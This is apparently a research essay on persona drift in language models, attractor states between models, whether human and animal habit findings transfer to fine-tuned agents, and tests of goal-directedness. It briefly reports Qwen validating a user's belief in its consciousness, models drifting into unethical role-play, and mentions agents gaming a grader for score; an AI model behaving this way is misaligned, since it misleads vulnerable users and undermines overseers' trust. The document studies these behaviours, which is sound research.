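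The axis is also present in base models. The researchers extracted it from the fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, then used it to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often gave themselves a spiritual purpose. So the Assistant seems to derive largely from human characters that the models had already learned in pretraining, as the persona selection model would predict.

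To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one case, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

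The content of the latest message mattered more than the length of the conversation. It accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Drift was also reversible. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information and answering unethical requests. After several practical questions, it had returned to its usual range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts. Length may still matter indirectly, since users are unlikely to open with the kind of message they send at turn 15.

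Drift along the axis can also make models respond harmfully. Keeping their activity along it from falling below a typical Assistant level reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, without reducing performance on ability tests.

Of the findings about long interactions, this one comes closest to fallback, because the model loses a trained disposition and no system prompt is involved. But, as with emergent misalignment, a move to another character isn't necessarily a move towards the base model, which can represent both ends of the axis. The drift can't be counted as fallback without the base models' continuations of the same conversations for comparison.

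### Drift in real coding sessions

The finding that coding keeps a model in character needs some qualification. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. At various points they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. A model asked for its favourite programming language might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after a long coding session.

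For 17 of 23 models, replies after a session were at least 0.3 points less Assistant-like, on a scale from 0 to 3, than replies after meaningless text of the same length. The gap was often there at the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily. It remained after compaction, in which the system replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about as much effect, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular history.

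This needn't contradict the Assistant Axis results. Lu and colleagues measured internal states while models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. Naming a favourite language also doesn't show that a model has become worse at programming. When the models continued the original task, the session's context made their tool use more accurate, presumably because it contained useful information. In ordinary chat, however, the same context led some models to break an instruction to reply with only a single command. The goal they lost there came from an instruction, and the context is the most likely cause, but the comparison included no base models, so pretraining could also have contributed.

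### Where conversations between models end up

When two copies of a model talk to each other without other input, they often settle into a characteristic kind of exchange, which researchers call an attractor state. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of these conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the tendencies it sees in the other.

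In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates on controversial topics. On a numerical measure of the text's content and style, conversations between copies of the same model began in similar ways but ended in regions that differed from model to model. When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards where its partner would have ended up. On a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67.

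Some of the debaters didn't keep to their instructions to support or oppose a proposal. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to favour it. Grok held its position. The partner's text clearly influenced the debaters, but so did something specific to each model. These models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so comparing them can't show which is responsible for the differences in behaviour.

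A better test is to follow one model through its training, as the blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* does with OLMo, an open model. It examines the theory that a model in an endless conversation returns to "base model mode" and produces repetitive text. Late in training on example answers, every conversation settled into two polite assistant messages, repeated word for word. After training on preferences, the conversations were more varied and included web-programming tutorials and fantasy stories. In a late stage of reinforcement learning, four of five conversations ended in short, serene lines about listening and waiting.

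The content changed with each stage of post-training. If the models were simply returning to the base model, it should have stayed much the same, since all these versions descend from that model. There were only five conversations per version, but the polite phrases in particular are hard to attribute to pretraining. The tendency to repeat whatever is already in the text could still come from pretraining, even if post-training supplied much of what gets repeated.

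## Which human and animal findings transfer to fine-tuned models

Theories in which habits and planning compete get much of their support from the finding that long practice makes behaviour insensitive to devaluation. Most attempts to reproduce this finding in people have failed, although *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes it as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans. The paper adds that Daw, Keramati, Miller and their colleagues all treated it as a key test of their models. If the finding held for language models too, longer post-training would make agents less responsive to changes in what their actions achieve.

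### Overtraining in animals

Adams reported in 1982 that extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever that had earned them food after the food lost its value, while moderately trained rats pressed less. Adams and Dickinson had reported the original devaluation experiment a year earlier.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, one group spent two days and the other seven on a schedule where a reward became available every 30 seconds on average. Before one test, the mice drank as much as they liked of the flavour they had been earning. Before another, they drank the other flavour, which filled them up without putting them off the earned one. The two-day group pressed less after drinking the earned flavour, while the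 seven-day group pressed about equally in both tests. The seven-day group also pressed more when free rewards arrived every 20 seconds and each press delayed the next one.

More practice doesn't always make behaviour more habitual. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats with two or eight training sessions showed no devaluation effect and rats with sixteen did, so practice at first made them more goal-directed. After extended training, the devaluation effect was absent again. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices in a multiple schedule*, rats worked on two levers with different rewards. After extensive training, they were still sensitive to devaluation if rewards became available every 90 seconds on average, but not if the interval was 15 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule had also received more rewards, so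 this comparison can't separate the effect of reward rate from the effect of total rewards.

### Overtraining in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the first demonstration in people. Participants in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract image. Sixteen people practised for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, the three-day group adjusted its pressing less than the one-day group did.

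de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failed attempts to produce habits through overtraining. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 6 or 99 training trials. The researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and checked whether students still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer training made no difference. It also made none when the threat was a loud noise, or in a game with abstract rewards.

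The other two experiments copied Tricomi's as closely as possible, but without the scanner. In the first, with 64 people, the one-day group pressed 1,897 times on average during training and the three-day group 8,642 times. In the second, with 51 people, the averages were 2,105 and 11,407. The three-day groups cut back on the snack they had eaten as much as the one-day groups did. In each experiment, the data were nearly four times as likely under a model with no effect of training as under a model that included one.

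A small difference in procedure might explain the original result. De Wit and colleagues reminded participants every day that they didn't have to press if they wanted no more of a snack, while Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. Tricomi's one-day group therefore took the test the day they heard it, and the three-day group two days later. The one-day group may have been more flexible mainly because the instruction was fresh, rather than because they had made fewer key presses. De Wit and colleagues suspect that such details are minor, but the same confound could easily arise with a language model, whose behaviour depends on where instructions appear in its context.

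Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, ran a larger replication with more than 300 people in four laboratories. The team, which included Tricomi, registered its analysis in advance and found no significant effect of training duration at any site. When they combined their data with the earlier studies, devaluation had a standardised effect of 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.23). If overtraining has an effect in this task, it is probably small.

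Pool and colleagues then looked for groups of participants who behaved differently. Many people hardly changed their pressing after devaluation, even after one day of training. Participants with less anxiety and worry seemed to start out goal-directed and become habitual with practice, while more anxious ones already looked habitual after moderate training. This could explain why the original experiment found an effect of training, since people who volunteer for brain scans tend to be less anxious than volunteers for other experiments. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and a later replication inside a scanner also found no effect of training.

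Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned, and they might have hoped to save it for later. So the researchers replaced the snacks with gold and diamonds that were worth money. After training, they told participants in a message that collecting gold would now reduce their earnings. Among 107 people, the amount of training again had no significant effect on sensitivity to devaluation. In fact, 77% of the overtrained group fell into the more sensitive of two clusters, compared with 56% of the group with minimal training.

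People who adjusted less also tended to show a smaller difference in how much they liked the two outcomes (a correlation of 0.32). The correlation was weaker in the data from Pool and colleagues (0.20) and from the later scanner study (0.28). The researchers didn't reproduce the effect of anxiety. These correlations are too weak to show that every apparent habit was a failed devaluation, but they make it hard to accept that one day of practice made most participants act out of habit.

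Other methods have given similar results. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the task so that responding prevented the reward, and found no effect of overtraining in three experiments. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, five times as much training made no difference, although all of it took place in one session. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made responses feel more automatic to participants, but no more habitual by the behavioural test.

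Most of the successes come from a different kind of test. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) had people learn which keys moved a character through a small maze, over either 200 or 600 trials. A second character then required different keys in some places, and participants had to switch between the two. The group with more practice made more errors consistent with the older key assignments, mainly between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the cue. By two to three seconds, people had corrected themselves and the difference had largely gone. The effect was reliable only when the task made deliberate control difficult, for instance by making participants remember which character they were moving.

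This fits the forced-response experiments, in which people who had to respond quickly gave old responses more often after longer practice. In both cases, the old response no longer worked, but nobody had devalued the outcome, so neither shows that practice makes people indifferent to what a response achieves.

Laboratory practice may be too short to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits form over weeks or months, in familiar places, with practice spread out over time, and reports inducing habits with a task designed around these problems. Rafei and colleagues also describe a study by Du and Haith in which overtraining made responses harder to hold back, but only when they relied on associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

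### The two-step task

To study habit in people without training them at length, many researchers use the two-step task that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. As *Active inference and the two-step task* describes it, a first choice leads to one of two places, the usual one 70% of the time and the rare one 30% of the time. The participant then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. After a reward, someone who relies on cached values, called a model-free learner, tends to repeat the first choice. A planner, or model-based learner, repeats it if it led to the usual place and switches if it led to the rare one.

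Most people show a mixture of these patterns, which researchers usually take as evidence that people use both systems. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that many of these people may be planners who have misunderstood the task. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they write that they had set out to study habit but found reward effects that neither caching nor planning could explain. Suspecting that participants were confused, they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story in which physical events caused each result. They expected the story to reduce confusion, but were surprised that all the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

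A participant who plans carefully can look like a habit learner if they misunderstand the task. For example, they might believe that a rare result means the two choices have swapped destinations. If a rare result leads to a reward, they would repeat the first choice, expecting to return to the same place. If it leads to no reward, they would switch. A model-free learner would do the same in both cases. A participant who holds this belief some of the time will look like a mixture of planner and habit learner.

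Researchers can also mistake model-free learning for planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) showed that small changes to the task's design can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that usually identifies planning.

This task is weak evidence that people have habits, but none of this shows that they lack them. Hare and Feher da Silva's criticism concerns the standard task, but Keramati and colleagues used a similar game in their experiment on depth-limited planning, so misunderstandings could have affected those results too.

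### What would have to match

Even a well-supported finding about people or animals may not apply to language models. For it to transfer, researchers must be able to do the same thing to a model that they did to the people or animals, not just something with the same name. The training histories should also be comparable in the respects that matter to the explanation of the finding, and that explanation shouldn't depend on brain anatomy.

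| Finding | Same manipulation? | Comparable history? | Works without brain anatomy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining makes behaviour insensitive to devaluation | Yes, by training for longer | Partly, since a model starts with a huge stock of other people's behaviour | Yes, if repetition is enough | The method transfers, but the result shouldn't be assumed |
| A new setting weakens a habit | Yes, by changing the format | No, because pretraining comes first and covers more settings | Yes, if the order of learning is what matters | Only the rule about order is worth testing |
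| Short preparation time brings out old responses | Only loosely, by limiting written reasoning | Yes, if training replaces one response with another | Unclear, since it needs a fast process and a slow one | The timing doesn't transfer |
| Stress makes people more habitual | No, a prompt can only describe stress | No | No, as far as it depends on hormones | Doesn't transfer |
| Rewards reduce Stroop errors | Only by changing the reward in training | Yes, some responses are far more practised than others | Yes, through a penalty for departing from the default | The formula transfers to training |
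| People plan a few steps and then rely on habit | Partly, by limiting how far a model reasons | Only if reinforcement learning has taught it what later situations are worth | Yes | The formula may transfer, but is untested |

Theories differ on whether the overtraining result depends on brain anatomy. When Manusky and colleagues temporarily suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum of overtrained mice, the mice became sensitive to devaluation again. If practice makes behaviour habitual by shifting control to that region, there is no reason to expect the same effect in a language model, which has no known counterpart to it. If repetition itself is the cause, as Miller and colleagues propose, a model could show the effect, because learning to imitate examples follows nearly the same rule as habit learning in their account.

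Du and Haith found a strong habit of not holding back only when their experiment drew on a lifetime of learning, rather than a few days of key presses. Pretraining resembles what people learn outside the laboratory more closely than fine-tuning does. This suggests that pretrained associations might be harder for a language model to hold back than newly trained ones, although developers can also train a model far more heavily than any psychologist can train a volunteer.

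The findings on stress are the weakest candidates for transfer. Stress in people involves worry, unpleasant feelings and a hormonal response, and psychologists have induced it by having people hold an arm in icy water. Writing "you are under great stress" in a prompt may not produce any of these in a model. The human evidence is also mixed. Any effect of such a prompt should therefore be attributed to what the model learned from text about stressed people, or from post-training.

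A formula can apply to language models even when the human findings behind it are doubtful. KL control describes models trained with a KL penalty because developers build the penalty into training, regardless of what researchers conclude about the Stroop effect. But the penalty applies only during training, so promising a finished model more reward wouldn't repeat the human experiment.

Quantities are the least likely to transfer. Three days, 8,642 presses and half a second have no equivalent in a model. Even "ten times as much training" isn't a fixed amount, because the effect of each training step depends on settings such as the learning rate, as it did in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

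### Why the test may transfer better than the results

A devaluation test is meaningful for any system that can learn about outcomes, and several factors that confound the result in people are easier to control in models.

Researchers can't be sure that a participant who has eaten a bowl of popcorn no longer wants popcorn points, and asking before the test might affect the result. With a language model, they can question one copy and test another. They can also give different information to identical copies, whereas human experiments compare groups of different people. And they can freeze the weights before the test. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* did this with simulated animals, switching off learning after training so that any change in behaviour had to come from the devaluation.

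A rat likes sugar before the experiment begins, but a language model may have no comparable attachment to an outcome. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a model's tendency to issue a command without teaching it what the command produces. The model would then persist because it doesn't know the outcome, as people sometimes do. Developers have also trained most models to follow instructions, so they might adjust perfectly to a clear announcement in every condition, and the experiment would then show nothing about the effect of practice. The human experiments may have had the same problem.

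### A devaluation test for a fine-tuned agent

Take an invented agent that collects vouchers for a user. One command brings red vouchers and another brings blue ones, and both kinds pay for the same deliveries. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Train copies of a base model until they can use both commands, with equal reward for either voucher.
2. Give the copies different amounts of further practice with the red command, say 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tasks in which only that command is available. Mix in unrelated tasks so that every copy receives the same total amount of training.
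3. Freeze the weights. Tell half the copies at each level of practice that red vouchers are now worthless, and tell the other half that blue ones are.
4. Offer both commands in a fresh context. Respond to either with the same neutral acknowledgement, and record only the first choice.
5. Ask further copies, given the same information, which command brings which voucher and what each voucher is worth.
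6. Repeat the test on the base model, using sample transcripts that contain both commands equally often.

The announcement must tell the agent that red vouchers are worthless but not mention the commands, so that the agent has to connect the red command with its outcome rather than just follow an instruction to stop using it. It should also make clear that the grader no longer rewards red vouchers, because otherwise a reward-seeking agent might keep collecting them for the score rather than from habit.

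A model with frozen weights can still learn within its context, so the neutral acknowledgement is still necessary. An agent that has used a command several times may also copy its earlier choices, and recording only the first choice avoids this problem.

The obvious measure is how often the agent still uses the red command when red vouchers are worthless. A better one is the gap between the two announcements:

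gap = logit(rate of red command if blue is worthless) − logit(rate of red command if red is worthless)

Suppose that the worthless voucher is worth 0, the other is worth 1, and the agent behaves as KL control predicts with λ = 0.5. The difference in reward then shifts the log odds by 2 towards the valuable voucher, whichever one that is and whatever the agent's default. An agent acting from a rigid habit wouldn't respond to the announcement.

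| Invented agent | Uses red command if red is worthless | Uses red command if blue is worthless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little practice, no default preference | 12% | 88% | 4 |
| Long practice, soft habit | 88% | 99.8% | 4 |
| Long practice, rigid habit | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The agent with the soft habit uses the worthless command 88% of the time, which most people would call a habit. Yet the announcement changes its log odds as much as it changes the barely practised agent's. Researchers who looked only at the first column of rates could not tell a strong bias from real indifference to the outcome. Comparing log odds would take many trials, though, because they are hard to estimate when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

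If an agent persisted more after more practice, even though it knew that red vouchers were worthless, that would be evidence of a habit from post-training. It would be fallback only if the base model showed the same preference. To look for fallback, researchers could choose two command names, one of which the base model clearly prefers, and train some copies to use the other. An agent that had fallen back would return to the base model's preferred command even when the voucher for that command was worthless.

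If agents rely on cached values, those with long practice should be slow to stop collecting a voucher that has become worthless. Keramati and colleagues' theory of planning time predicts a smaller delay if the two vouchers were equally valuable during training. If the agent is playing a sensible character, the amount of practice should hardly matter, because such a character would stop collecting worthless vouchers.

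Researchers have already run parts of this test. Liu and colleagues changed an agent's task after fine-tuning, but they did so through an instruction. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about a grader, but they didn't vary how much a model had practised a particular action. Neither group compared its results with a base model's.

### What existing tests of goal-directedness measure

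Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow separates unwillingness from inability. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block any number of times with an unreliable instrument. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height as a task on its own. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task. If towers of two random blocks averaged 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 16.8 cm, and its actual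 towers averaged 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness would be 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, although they could estimate heights reasonably well when that was their only task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. Much stronger agents have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

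A low score shows that a model didn't use an ability, but not what controlled its behaviour instead. The score compares the model with a policy that chooses actions at random, so it can't show whether the model moved towards its pretrained default. A high score doesn't rule out habit either, since a habit that suits the task will produce a perfect score until the task changes. Everitt and colleagues recognise a similar limit in another of their metrics, which counts the measurements a model takes before it stops. The count doesn't distinguish deliberate persistence from getting stuck in repetition.

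*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closer to devaluation. It tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes drawn as text. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change performance, so the agent wasn't just following a preference for certain directions. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

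The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of mazes, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71% against 76%).

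The researchers could also recover a rough map of the maze from the agent's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with this map. After the agent reasoned in writing, its activity contained more information about the next move and less about the layout and later moves. A devaluation test could use the same technique to check whether a persistent agent still represents the outcome it used to work for, though finding one wouldn't prove that the representation guides the agent's choice.

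The useless key looks like a devalued outcome, but nobody had first trained this agent to collect keys in these mazes or varied how often it did so. It may pursue the key because of pretraining, since keys in stories and games are usually worth having, or because of some part of post-training. Running the base model in the same mazes would help separate these explanations. Researchers could also replace the key with an invented object that has no associations in ordinary text, train agents to fetch it for different lengths of time, and then test whether they still fetch it when told that every door is already open.
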